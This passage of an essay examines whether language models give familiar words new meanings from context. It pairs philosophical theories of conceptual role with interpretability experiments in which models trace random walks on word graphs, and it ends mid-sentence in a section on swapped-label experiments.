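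Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways to mimic different sensory systems. Networks trained on the same encoding arranged the colours very similarly, with correlations above 0.87. For three of the encodings, correlations between networks trained on different encodings were above 0.8. In another experiment they varied the number of units in the middle layer from one to ten. The networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93. For one of the encodings, the correlation between a network's arrangement and that of its inputs was only 0.23, so the networks had apparently arranged the colours to suit the task rather than copying the inputs. However, networks that learned the same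 task did not always arrange the colours similarly. In the same experiment, networks trained on two different encodings had a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell put down to shorter training.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare a computer model with a brain. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) explains that they have to establish which units of the model correspond to which channels of brain data. Comparing distances avoids this pairing.

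Fodor and Lepore objected that the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, not properties such as colour or weight, and that similar brain states need not have similar contents. They imagined two people who both place rocks on scales from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. One of them also has a scale for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. Fodor and Lepore asked whether the two people have similar concepts of a rock just because they agree on the three shared scales.

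This example is a problem for anyone who compares only the shared dimensions, as Churchland sometimes suggests. It is less of a problem for Laakso and Cottrell, because they measure distances in the whole space, where the second person's rocks would presumably be closer to animals. But the broader objection still applies, because matching distances don't reveal what the points represent. Laakso and Cottrell know that a point represents a particular colour sample only because they recorded which sample produced it.

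Conceptual role theorists have a further reason for caution, which is that distances between words can capture at most part of a word's role. The distance from "apple" to "fruit" is the same as the distance from "fruit" to "apple", but inference runs in only one direction, since all apples are fruit but not all fruit are apples. Distances still let researchers compare how a system arranges its words before and after a new pattern of use, and judge how large the change is.

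Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, made such a comparison with a simple model of word use, counting which words appear within ten words of each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words). Then they added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words and counted again. All the similarity scores they list for "know" changed, as a holist would expect, but by less than 0.001, and its nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. By contrast, the nearest neighbours of "glass" changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

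This is good evidence that a system in which every word depends on the others can change a lot in one place and hardly at all elsewhere. The models give each word a single fixed vector, so the result may not carry over to activations in a present-day language model. It also doesn't show that "glass" acquired a new meaning in any ordinary sense, because English speakers already used the word both as Stein does and as Hemingway does. Stein uses it twice, and Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café, where glasses are for drinking from.

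### A new belief, a new meaning or a temporary label

Suppose you start a job in a warehouse and a colleague tells you, "Apple is next to hammer." You might interpret this in at least three ways.

If the warehouse stocks fruit and tools, your colleague may be tersely telling you that the apples are on the shelf beside the hammers. In that case you have gained a new belief about apples. Everything you already believed about them still applies, and you can combine it with what you have just learned. For example, you already knew that apples are edible, so you now know where to find food.

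But perhaps the staff have always given their loading bays odd names, and "apple" is one of them. Then the word has a new meaning, at least in the warehouse. You can sweep apple, park a lorry in it and complain that it floods when it rains, but you can't eat it, and it didn't grow on a tree. After a few months, you think of the bay when you hear "apple".

Or your colleague might be running a memory game and have stuck a card with a random word on each bay for the next ten minutes. In that case "apple" is a temporary label, like x in an algebra problem, and "violin" would have worked just as well. You need to remember which cards are next to each other.

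If someone asks what is next to apple, you will answer "hammer" in all three cases. The cases differ in what else you are prepared to infer and do. Quine's arguments suggest that there may be no sharp line between a new belief and a new meaning, but the warehouse cases differ enough that we can distinguish them without one.

The difference between a new meaning and a temporary label is also one of degree. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami holds that only the beliefs relevant in a given context contribute to what a word means there. When someone offers you sugar for your coffee, your belief that sugar is sweet is relevant, but your beliefs about where it comes from are not. A follower of Bilgrami could say that "apple" really does have a new, if short-lived, meaning during the game. Harman's example of a private notation that someone invents to solve a single problem also suggests that a meaning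 can be short-lived. The label probably seems less than a meaning because you can do so little with it, rather than because it lasts only ten minutes.

### Four tests

These cases suggest four tests of whether a word has taken on a new meaning.

The word should support new inferences. If you know that apple is next to hammer and hammer is next to cloud, you should be able to work out, without being told, that you can get from apple to cloud by way of hammer. Someone who has merely memorized the sentence would fail this test, though you could pass it in any of the three warehouse cases. People can dispute what counts as an inference. Fodor and Lepore, for the sake of argument, initially count any tendency for one belief to cause another, including "mere associations", which makes the test easy to pass. The test is much harder by the standard of Brandom, who denies that a parrot trained to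 squawk "That's red" has the concept of red.

The word's old inferences should be suspended where they conflict with the new use. Once you know that "apple" names a loading bay, you should stop concluding that the place called "apple" is edible, although you can still conclude that about the apple in your lunch. This difference separates learning a new name from changing a belief about fruit. But dropping an inference isn't always a sign of a new meaning. People who learned that whales aren't fish stopped inferring "fish" from "whale", and we would naturally say they corrected a mistake about whales. Whether they also changed the word's meaning depends on which inferences were part of that meaning, which is Quine's problem again. Occasional slips don't prove much either, since a new employee might think of fruit for weeks while knowing what the name means.

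The new role should carry over to other tasks. Someone who has learned the names of the bays can draw a plan of them, direct a driver or decide where to put a heavy crate, while someone who has only played the memory game may only be able to name the next card. How far a role has to carry over is debatable, because Harman's inventor means something by a symbol that may never have a second use. A person can also fail at a new task for unrelated reasons, such as being bad at drawing plans.

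Finally, the internal encoding of the new use should cause these effects. If your brain activity mirrored the layout of the bays, but disrupting that activity made no difference to what you said or did, it wouldn't be part of how you understood "apple". Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparing systems by the geometry of their representations can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanisms, so a match in distances can't replace a test that disrupts the activity. Block and Harman have good reason to insist on such a test, since for them a role consists partly of what goes on inside the speaker. Brandom would care more about whether the other staff hold you to what you say about apple. Fodor and Lepore think we may have to go back to the kind of theory on which "dog" means dog because of some connection between the word and the animals. On that kind of theory, you could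 pass all four tests and still not mean the bay by "apple", because the word might not be connected to the bay in the right way.

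## How does the graph tracing task turn the theory into an experiment?

The task Park and colleagues designed is similar to the warehouse memory game, except that nobody tells the language model that the words label places. The model gets only a long string of words to continue.

### Building the prompt

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points called nodes, some of which have links between them. In their main example, Park and colleagues put sixteen words on a square grid:

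| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | bird | car | egg |
| Row 2 | house | milk | plane | opera |
| Row 3 | box | sand | sun | mango |
| Row 4 | rock | math | code | phone |

Each word links to the words directly above, below and beside it. "Apple" has two neighbours, "bird" and "house", while "milk" has four. Of the 120 possible pairs of words, 24 are linked.

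A program writes each prompt by taking a random walk on the grid. It picks a starting word, then repeatedly moves to a random neighbour of the current word, for up to 1,400 words. One walk on this grid begins "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The walk can double back, so "apple bird apple" is possible.

The words must be familiar, because a made-up word would have no pretrained meaning to compete with the new use. Their placement must be random so that the model can't infer the answer from pretrained meanings. Nothing in ordinary English suggests that "opera" should be next to "mango". A single arrangement could still match a few existing associations by chance, so later experimenters reshuffle the words. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the task, draws a new arrangement for each of 200 trials from a pool of 64 common nouns.

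Park and colleagues also used a honeycomb of 30 words, where no word has more than three neighbours, and a ring of ten. The words on the ring are all fruit and vegetables, but they aren't arranged by similarity, so "apple" sits between "banana" and "lettuce". For the ring, the prompt is a series of random neighbouring pairs, such as "apple, banana" and then "orange, onion". Pairs cover the links evenly, whereas a walk that can only go back and forth around a ring may linger in one part of it. But the last word of one pair and the first word of the next usually aren't linked, so the model also has to work out where the pairs begin.

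### From activations to a map

Park and colleagues ran these prompts mainly through Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta whose activations anyone can inspect. At a given layer, they averaged the activations for each word's occurrences in the last 50 tokens to get its class-mean vector. Averaging smooths out the differences between one occurrence of "milk" and the next, and using only recent tokens means the model has already seen most of the walk.

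A random walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbours, so a corner word such as "apple" makes up about one word in 24. In a window of 50 tokens, it appears only twice on average and may not appear at all. To collect more occurrences, Park and colleagues ran as many walks as there were words, each from a different starting point. The resulting 16 windows contain 800 words, including about 33 occurrences of "apple" and twice as many of "milk".

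The averages for corner words are still noisier than the others. In a 2026 replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome objects to this unevenness and instead averages the last four occurrences of every word. Another replication, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, keeps a fixed window but lengthens it to 200 tokens.

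The last step is to plot the class-mean vectors along their first two principal components. If the model's representations reflect the graph's structure, neighbouring words should be close together and the plot should look like the grid, perhaps rotated or flipped.

### Scoring the predictions

To measure how well the model predicts the walk, Park and colleagues add up the probabilities that it gives to all the permissible next words. If the walk has reached word w(t), the valid-neighbour probability is

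V(t) = Σ P(w | w(1), …, w(t)), summed over every word w that has a link to w(t)

They illustrate the score with a chain of four words, apple–car–bird–water. Suppose the walk is at "car", and the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.4 and "bird" a probability of 0.3. Both are neighbours of "car", so the score is 0.7. The other 0.3 went to "water", "car" itself or words outside the chain.

As a baseline, a model that divided its probability equally among the words on the sixteen-word grid would score 18.8% on average, because the average word has three neighbours. Nothing at the start of a prompt indicates which sixteen words will appear, so the first part of any improvement may only reflect the model learning which words are in use.

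The score also ignores how the model divides probability between neighbours. At "car", giving 0.7 to "apple" and nothing to "bird" would still score 0.7, so a model could get a perfect score by predicting only one neighbour of each word. It could do this by repeating word pairs from earlier in the walk. If "bird" followed "apple" once, "bird" is a valid prediction whenever "apple" comes up again.

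Two variants of the task are designed so that this kind of copying doesn't help. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the model has to name the word two steps away in a given direction, and the experimenters leave out questions where the answer appeared exactly two positions before or after the starting word. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the walk moves between sixteen hidden nodes on a grid, each of which produces one of its own four words at random. The experimenters keep some word transitions out of the walks and then test the model on them, so it has no earlier example to copy. The model still favours words from neighbouring nodes.

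### Scoring the geometry

A map that looks like a grid is suggestive, but Park and colleagues also wanted a number. They used Dirichlet energy, which measures how far apart linked words are in the model's representations:

E = Σ ‖h(i) − h(j)‖², summed over every pair of linked words i and j

Here h(i) is the class-mean vector of word i, and ‖h(i) − h(j)‖² is the squared distance between two such vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Low energy means that neighbours on the graph have vectors that are close together in the model.

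In the four-word chain, let each word's vector be a single number, its position on a line. If "apple", "car", "bird" and "water" are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, each of the three links spans a distance of 1 and the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If they are at 0, 3, 1 and 2, the links span 3, 2 and 1, and the energy is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The same four positions are in use, but the second arrangement ignores the chain. (Park and colleagues' formula counts each link once in each direction, which doubles both figures and doesn't affect comparisons.)

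Energy can also fall for uninteresting reasons. If all four words are at the same position, the energy is 0, the lowest possible value, although the model no longer distinguishes between the words. Shrinking the whole arrangement has a similar effect. To exclude such cases, Park and colleagues also standardise the vectors, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are:

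| Positions of apple, car, bird, water | Energy | Standardised energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.4 |
| 0, 3, 1, 2 | 14 | 11.2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | undefined |

Identical positions have a standard deviation of zero, and nobody can divide by zero. The price of standardising is that it can amplify noise.

Even then, the energy depends directly only on linked pairs. Suppose the chain is bent so that its four words sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The energy is still 3, but "apple" and "water", which are three links apart, are now as close together as linked words. Lepori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the correlation between distances in the model and distances on the graph across all pairs of words, much like Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of two networks. This correlation is 1 for the straight chain and about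 0.32 for the square.

### The same experiment on people

Neuroscientists had already run a version of this experiment with pictures. In *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017) assigned twelve objects at random to the nodes of a graph and showed 23 volunteers about 1,600 pictures in the order of a random walk. They adjusted the walk so that at least three other objects came between two appearances of the same one. The volunteers had to press one of two buttons depending on which way round each object was. The instructions did not mention any pattern in the order.

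The next day, the volunteers lay in a brain scanner and saw seven of the objects in random order. The analysis relied on a brain region's tendency to respond less to a picture if it has just responded to something it represents similarly. In the entorhinal cortex, which also helps animals keep track of where they are, the response to an object grew with the number of links between it and the previous object. When Garvert and colleagues treated these responses as distances and drew a map from them, distances on the map had a correlation of 0.65 with distances on the graph. Objects a few links apart had also tended to appear further apart in time, but in a direct comparison the number of links predicted the brain response and the time between them did not.

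None of the volunteers had noticed that the order followed a structure, but the structure still seems to have affected behaviour. Another 26 people went through the same training, and on the second day they reacted faster to an object if the one before it was close on the graph. A measure that counts all the routes between two objects and gives short routes more weight predicted their reaction times, but the plain number of links didn't.

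In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024) recorded single neurons in 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. For each patient, they chose six pictures of people that particular neurons already responded to. After the patients had seen the pictures in the order of a walk on a six-node graph, some neurons responded more to the graph neighbours of their preferred picture and less to the preferred picture itself. The stronger response to neighbours persisted when the pictures were shown in random order again.

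These are precedents for a brain learning a hidden graph from a sequence, but they are weaker precedents for a change of meaning, because someone who has learned that a certain picture often comes before the policeman still sees a policeman.

The timing of the measurements also affects how to interpret the language model results. Garvert and colleagues looked for the graph a day after participants were exposed to it, in responses to a sequence that no longer followed it, so any trace of the graph had to come from memory. Park and colleagues read the activations during the walk itself, when the word just before "milk" is always one of its neighbours. Attention heads carry information forward from earlier words, so "milk" could come to resemble its neighbours merely because they keep appearing before it. A closer parallel to the human studies would follow the walk with the same words in random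 order and look for the grid in the activations for that random sequence.

### What happens to meaning along the way

The task first reduces a word's role to its links to other words. This reduction has some basis in the theory, since Block's example of "force", "mass" and "momentum" shows that words can get their meanings together, from their relations to one another. The sixteen words on the grid get their new roles in the same way. The reduction also gives the experimenters a complete description of the role the model is supposed to learn, which they never have with ordinary words.

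But links between words are too simple to define a concept such as negation. In the University of Hong Kong's excerpts, Harman says that a concept expresses "not" if applying it to a thought gives a second thought that is obviously inconsistent with the first, and that follows from anything else obviously inconsistent with the first. Nothing on the grid is inconsistent with anything else. "Apple" never comes before "opera", but nothing in the prompt excludes that order, so a model's low probability for "opera" after "apple" may mean that it represents the order as impossible or just that the order didn't appear in the prompt.

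The links can't express consequence either, because they are the same in both directions, as distances are. An experimenter could use one-way links, but these would still only show which word may come next, and "bird" doesn't follow from "apple" the way "mammal" follows from "vixen".

Adjacency is also the only relation between words on the grid. An ordinary apple is related to other things in different ways, since it is a kind of fruit, has a core and costs less than a phone. On the grid, "apple" has the same relation to "bird" as to "house". There isn't even an "above" or a "beside", because turning the grid on its side leaves every link in place. If we saw only the pattern of links and not the words, we couldn't tell "apple" from the words at the other corners, "egg", "rock" and "phone".

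The task also leaves out perception and action, which Block and Harman both count as part of a word's role. The model has nothing to perceive and can only predict another word. A next-word prediction score also measures a word's role in only one of the many circumstances that Block's definition covers.

The prompt shows the model only which words occur next to each other, not the links themselves. A person can read "Apple is next to hammer" as a claim that is true or false, but the string "apple bird milk" makes no claim, so Brandom would find no commitments in it to keep track of. Co-occurrence also carries information that isn't in the links, such as "milk" appearing twice as often as "apple", and a short walk leaves some links out.

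Finally, the map and the energy measure a word's new meaning only by where its class-mean vector lies relative to those of the other words on the graph. Words that aren't on the graph don't enter the calculation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, "apple" could move closer to "bird" and "house" while staying as close as before to "pear", and the energy would still fall. So low energy can be evidence that the activations encode the context-defined meaning, but testing for semantic override in the representations requires a separate comparison.

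## Do the model's representations come to mirror the graph?

In Llama-3.1-8B, the representations do come to mirror the graph. As the walk on the sixteen-word grid gets longer, the map of the words' class-mean vectors after layer 26 (of 32) comes to look like the grid, with linked words side by side. Park and colleagues found the same for the ring, where the words form a circle in the order of their links. *ICLR* also includes maps of the honeycomb.

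The layer matters as well as the length of the context. The ring puts "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. In layer 6 their points are close together, as expected of two fruits. By about layer 26 they are nearly opposite each other, and longer prompts make this more pronounced. Park and colleagues conclude that early layers can stay closer to pretrained meanings, which later layers override. Context doesn't always override the pretrained arrangement so completely, as their experiment with the days of the week shows.

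The grid on the map is also slightly distorted, with wider spacing in the middle than at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk, which visits the four inner words more often than the outer ones.

They also measured Dirichlet energy as the context grew. It fell to its minimum shortly before the valid-neighbour probability began to climb quickly. They take this to mean that the model learns the graph's structure before it can make valid predictions. The order of events fits that reading, but it would also fit if the vectors of neighbours quickly became similar and the predictions improved later for some other reason.

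### Why low energy would draw the graph

Park and colleagues propose that the model searches for the right structure for its data by internally minimising an energy. Formally, they hypothesise that the energy of the class-mean vectors at a given layer decreases as the context gets longer.

This would help to explain the maps, because arrangements of words with low energy tend to look like the graph, once we exclude the one that puts every word at the same point. Take the chain apple–car–bird–water again and give each word a position on a line. Require the four positions to add up to zero and their squares to add up to one, so that the words can neither all coincide nor bunch up to save energy. The best arrangement is the first row of this table:

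| Pattern | apple | car | bird | water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | −0.65 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Middle | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Fastest | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 3.41 |

The slowest pattern puts the words in the order of the chain. Evenly spaced words would have an energy of 0.60, slightly higher than this pattern's. The middle pattern has the lowest energy of those at right angles to the slowest one, meaning that multiplying the two rows number by number and adding the results gives zero. The fastest pattern is the remaining one, which changes sign at every link.

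A graph's spectral embedding is a drawing that uses the two lowest-energy patterns as horizontal and vertical coordinates. A ring is drawn as a circle and a square grid as a grid. Park and colleagues prove a theorem that connects these drawings to their maps. If the class-mean vectors have the lowest possible energy while still varying by certain minimum amounts along several directions, then their first two principal components are the two coordinates of the spectral embedding. The arrangement with every word at one point is excluded because principal component analysis begins by subtracting the mean.

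To test the prediction, they calculated the cosine between each component and the matching coordinate. A cosine of 1 means that the two lists of numbers are proportional, while unrelated lists of sixteen numbers would typically score around 0.2. (They ignore the sign, since a mirror image of the graph is just as good.)

| Graph | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
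| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Honeycomb | 0.745 | 0.755 |

The grid and the ring match very well. The vectors for the grid and honeycomb come from the model's last layer, and those for the ring come from layer 10, where the ring is visible. The honeycomb's lower scores are harder to interpret because the cosines compare one component at a time. A perfect grid rotated by 45 degrees would score only 0.71 on both components, so a score of about 0.75 could reflect a poor map or a good but partly rotated one.

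### Is the model minimising energy?

The theorem describes the map at minimum energy, but the hypothesis is only that the energy falls, and it could fall a long way without getting near the minimum. A match between the map and the spectral embedding also wouldn't prove that the model is minimising anything, since another process could produce the same arrangement.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) describe such a process in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. Two of them also worked on the original study, but they now argue that falling energy is a consequence and not the cause. Energy minimisation doesn't explain why a model would minimise energy, or why the energy levels off above zero when it would be easy to put all the words at one point.

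Their alternative is based on patterns like those in the table. Any arrangement of the four words on a line is a mixture of the slowest, middle and fastest patterns, apart from a shift of all the words together. Yang and colleagues prove that in a simplified language model, under certain assumptions about what the attention heads attend to, the fast patterns shrink relative to the slow ones as the context gets longer and the number of layers grows. The remaining arrangement resembles the spectral embedding. Fast patterns have high energy, so the total energy falls as they shrink, but it doesn't reach zero because the slow patterns remain.

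The proof assumes how the attention heads behave, and the assumed types of attention make up just over 70% of the attention connections in real models. But the account predicts that energy in the slowest patterns will rise, whereas the energy hypothesis does not predict this. When Yang and colleagues split the energy in Llama-3.1-8B by pattern and followed it from layer to layer, they found that it rose in the slowest patterns while the total fell.

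They also offer a different explanation of the cramped edges. In their analysis, the model in effect uses a version of the graph that gives more weight to links between often-visited words, and the spectral embedding of that graph is narrower at the edges. Some cramping is expected anyway, because even in the four-word chain the lowest-energy arrangement has smaller gaps at the ends (0.38) than in the middle (0.54).

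The map can also become clearer without the energy falling. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a sixteen-word ring. The map showed only part of the ring after 200 words, but showed it clearly after 1,400. The normalised energy should have fallen, but it went from 0.785 to 0.828. The later figure has a margin of ±0.076, so this is probably best read as no change. The map shows only two directions while the energy adds up thousands, so a clear map doesn't guarantee that linked words have become closer overall.

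### A slow phase and a fast phase

Park and colleagues plotted the valid-neighbour probability against context length on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space. The probability rose slowly at first and then much faster. They fitted a straight line to each phase and called the point where the lines meet the transition. The transition comes later on larger grids and follows a power law, so multiplying the grid size by a given factor multiplies the context needed by a fixed factor.

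They suggest this might resemble percolation. For example, if builders add roads at random between neighbouring towns in a region with no roads, the towns at first form only small connected clusters. Then, after relatively few further roads, most of the towns belong to one large network.

Energy gives a reason to expect something similar in the model. Suppose the model has picked up only some of the links, so the graph is still in separate pieces. Placing all the words of each piece at a single point gives an energy of 0, and the map then shows only which words belong to which piece. The lowest-energy map has to show the grid only once the pieces join up.

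Park and colleagues call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small, which blurs transitions of this kind, and a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ at least a hundredfold. I see a further problem, at least for the grid. Each step of a walk starts where the last one ended, so the links used so far always form a single connected piece. The model's version of the graph could be in pieces only if the model failed to encode or retain some links from the walk.

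### Could the model just be remembering?

To check whether Llama is merely repeating word pairs from earlier in the prompt, Park and colleagues compare it with an idealised copier that scores 1 if the current word has already appeared and 0 if it hasn't. If there are n words and each is equally likely at every step, the copier's expected score after l words is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

With 25 words, the chance that a given word doesn't appear at a particular step is 24/25, or 0.96. The chance that it doesn't appear in 50 steps is 0.96^50, or about 0.13, so the copier scores about 0.87 after 50 words. A copier that requires the word to have appeared twice scores about 0.60.

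Neither curve fits Llama's results on a 25-word grid or a 50-word ring. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, Llama generally did worse than both copiers. Park and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't explain Llama's performance.

The comparison rules out perfect recall after one or two sightings. But doing worse than a perfect copier is weak evidence that the model is doing something cleverer than copying. A model that had worked out the shape of the grid could predict links it hadn't yet seen, so we might expect it to do better than the copier. On the sixteen-word grid, the formula gives 0.96 after 50 words, but in the replication by *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Llama-3.1-8B took about 1,000 words to reach 0.90.

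An imperfect copier could easily be that slow. Suppose a copier that has seen a word s times gives its known neighbours a total probability of s/(s + 2). That total is 0.33 after one sighting, 0.50 after two and 0.90 after eighteen. On a sixteen-word grid, a word appears eighteen times on average only after 288 words. This copier infers nothing about the graph, yet its curve would be far below the idealised one. Induction circuits, the attention heads that copy word pairs in real models, may well improve gradually in a similar way.

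The shape of Llama's curve doesn't rule out copying either, because the idealised copier also has a slow phase and a fast phase on a logarithmic axis. With 25 words in the graph, lengthening the context from one word to two adds 4 percentage points to the copier's score, and lengthening it from 25 to 50 adds 23. The context the copier needs also grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of words in the graph, which is a power law. Finding a power law in the model's results is therefore compatible with copying, though its steepness might distinguish the model from a copier.

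The formula is also approximate for a walk, which tends to linger in one part of the grid and so takes longer to reach every word. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* avoids this problem by checking in the actual walks how often the current word has already been followed by another word. The paper treats the resulting curves as indications of when copying becomes possible, "rather than upper bounds on graph learning".

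Yang and colleagues also tried a noisy walk, in which 1% of the steps jumped to a random word. A copier that treated every pair it had seen as valid would keep repeating some of these errors, but once the context was long enough, every step Llama predicted followed a real link. This is further evidence against the idealised copier, but not against a copier that favours frequent pairs, because each false pair is rare.

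*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* reports a more direct attempt to separate copying from knowledge of the graph. The experimenters gave Gemma-2-27B a walk on a 36-word grid and inserted a five-word test walk. Late in a long context, the model favoured grid neighbours over other words, and it made almost no difference whether the same five words had already appeared once in that order. But the experiment excluded only repeated runs of four or five words, so every pair of adjacent words in the test walk could have appeared earlier.

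The version with hidden nodes does withhold particular pairs, but the four words in each node are similar in meaning, such as four animals or four foods. A model that has seen one animal followed by one food could expect other foods after other animals, which is still a loose kind of copying.

### Other models and other graphs

Park and colleagues also report similar geometry in Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. In all of them, the energy reached its minimum before accuracy began to improve. The ring's location varied, though. The published maps come from layers 10 to 20, depending on the model, and in Llama-3.2-1B the ring appeared in the second and third principal components instead of the first two. Researchers who can choose the layer and components after seeing the results have more chances to find the shape they are looking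 for.

Lepori and colleagues relied less on pictures. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words, with many random placements of the words. In general, as the context grew, the energy fell relative to the distances between all pairs of words, and the correlation between distances in the model and distances on the graph rose. This is the strongest evidence that the original finding holds beyond the original experiments.

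In OLMo-2-13B, however, the geometry for the 16-word line formed quickly and collapsed much later in the context. In Gemma-3-4B, the 25-word grid developed less regularly, although the correlation still rose. The context length that gave the best match ranged from 100 to 1,600, depending on the model, the graph and the prompt format. For OLMo and the 16-word line, it was 150 when the sequence began the model's own reply and 1,400 when the sequence was in a user's message. So the hypothesis that energy keeps falling as context grows doesn't seem to hold for every model and graph, and a researcher who tests only one length could miss geometry that forms early and later disappears.

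In a replication with Llama-3.1-8B, jackransome also tried several new graph shapes, including one whose map looks like a flat projection of a three-dimensional object. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* covers three Qwen3 models and five graphs, including a triangular grid and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join up). After walks of only 48 to 80 words, a simple probe could tell linked pairs of words from unlinked ones much better than chance. This test is less demanding than a map, because the experimenters trained the probe to find the links, whereas principal component analysis uses no information about the graph.

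*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) extends the task to models that reuse their layers. Some start training with few layers and grow by copying them, and others run the same block of layers more than once. On this task, the study measures only valid-neighbour probability, so it doesn't show whether these models form a map.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues placed the same sixteen words on both a grid and a ring, then built prompts that mixed 100-word stretches of walks on each. When the two graphs were equally common, the activations after 1,400 words showed both shapes, in separate sets of directions at right angles to each other. Each word's class-mean vector reflected its neighbours on both graphs.

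## Does the new use replace the old meaning?

When a prompt contains two graphs, a model can encode both. Usually, though, a new use of a word competes with an arrangement that the model learned in training. The sixteen words on the grid are largely unrelated in ordinary English, so the competition there is weak. Park and colleagues ran a harder test with the days of the week, whose order any language model has learned.

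### Two circles for seven days

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found seven separate positions rather than a continuous ring on which Monday evening would lie partway between Monday and Tuesday. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a clock time to a sentence moved the day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding a phrase such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far.

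Gupta and colleagues also took thousands of web page excerpts that ended in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the excerpt shifted the activations for all seven days together but didn't rotate them around the circle. Ordinary context therefore doesn't seem to change how the days are arranged.

Park and colleagues tried to disrupt the calendar circle that the days of the week form in a model's representations. They shuffled the days onto a new ring, linking days that aren't adjacent in the calendar, and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long series of pairs of neighbours from this ring. After layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar circle. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, where the Dirichlet energy fell as the context grew.

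At first the model predicted calendar neighbours, as if the prompt were an ordinary list of days. The probability of these predictions fell quickly and then more slowly, while the model began to predict neighbours on the new ring. So the model's behaviour showed semantic override, but in its representations the pretrained order remained more prominent than the new one.

### How the calendar can survive

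These results are compatible because one set of vectors can contain several arrangements. Suppose the new ring links each day to the day two after it, so that the order is Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday. Draw one circle with the days in calendar order and another with the days in the new order, each with a radius of 1. Let each day's vector consist of four numbers: its two coordinates on the calendar circle, then its two coordinates on the new one. These are some of the distances from Monday:

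| Day | Distance on the calendar circle | Distance on the new circle |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| Wednesday | 1.56 | 0.87 |
| Thursday | 1.95 | 1.56 |

If a later layer reads only the last two numbers, it will treat Wednesday as Monday's neighbour, whatever the first two numbers are. Now make the calendar circle slightly larger. Principal component analysis will put it in the first two components and the new circle in the next two, even if the model uses only the new one. (Some other ways of shuffling the days would separate less cleanly.)

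A model may make little use of even a large and tidy structure in a particular task. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions that involve counting forward through the days or months. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a different method in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month is six months after August, this model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

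The calendar circle in the shuffled-days experiment therefore shows that the old order is still available, but not that it influences the predictions. The new ring might also have no influence on them, since the model could predict the new neighbours by copying pairs from the prompt.

Nor does the old circle have to disappear. Warehouse staff who call a loading bay "apple" still know that apples are edible.

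### Swapped labels

Another group of experiments seems to show that small models can't override a word's meaning at all. In these, a model sees a few examples with the wrong labels and then labels texts itself, for example marking film reviews as positive or negative.

Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two influential earlier results. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues reported that models became only slightly less accurate when the examples had random labels. This suggested that models rely mostly on what the labels already mean, although random labels contain no new rule to learn. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues swapped the labels consistently. Very large models could eventually follow the swap, but smaller ones couldn't.

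Krishna Kumar repeated the swap with eight tasks and eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using one to eight examples. The main measure, a "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model on every task. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples can't change what a label means for models of this size.

The rate is defined as the probability, after swapped examples, that

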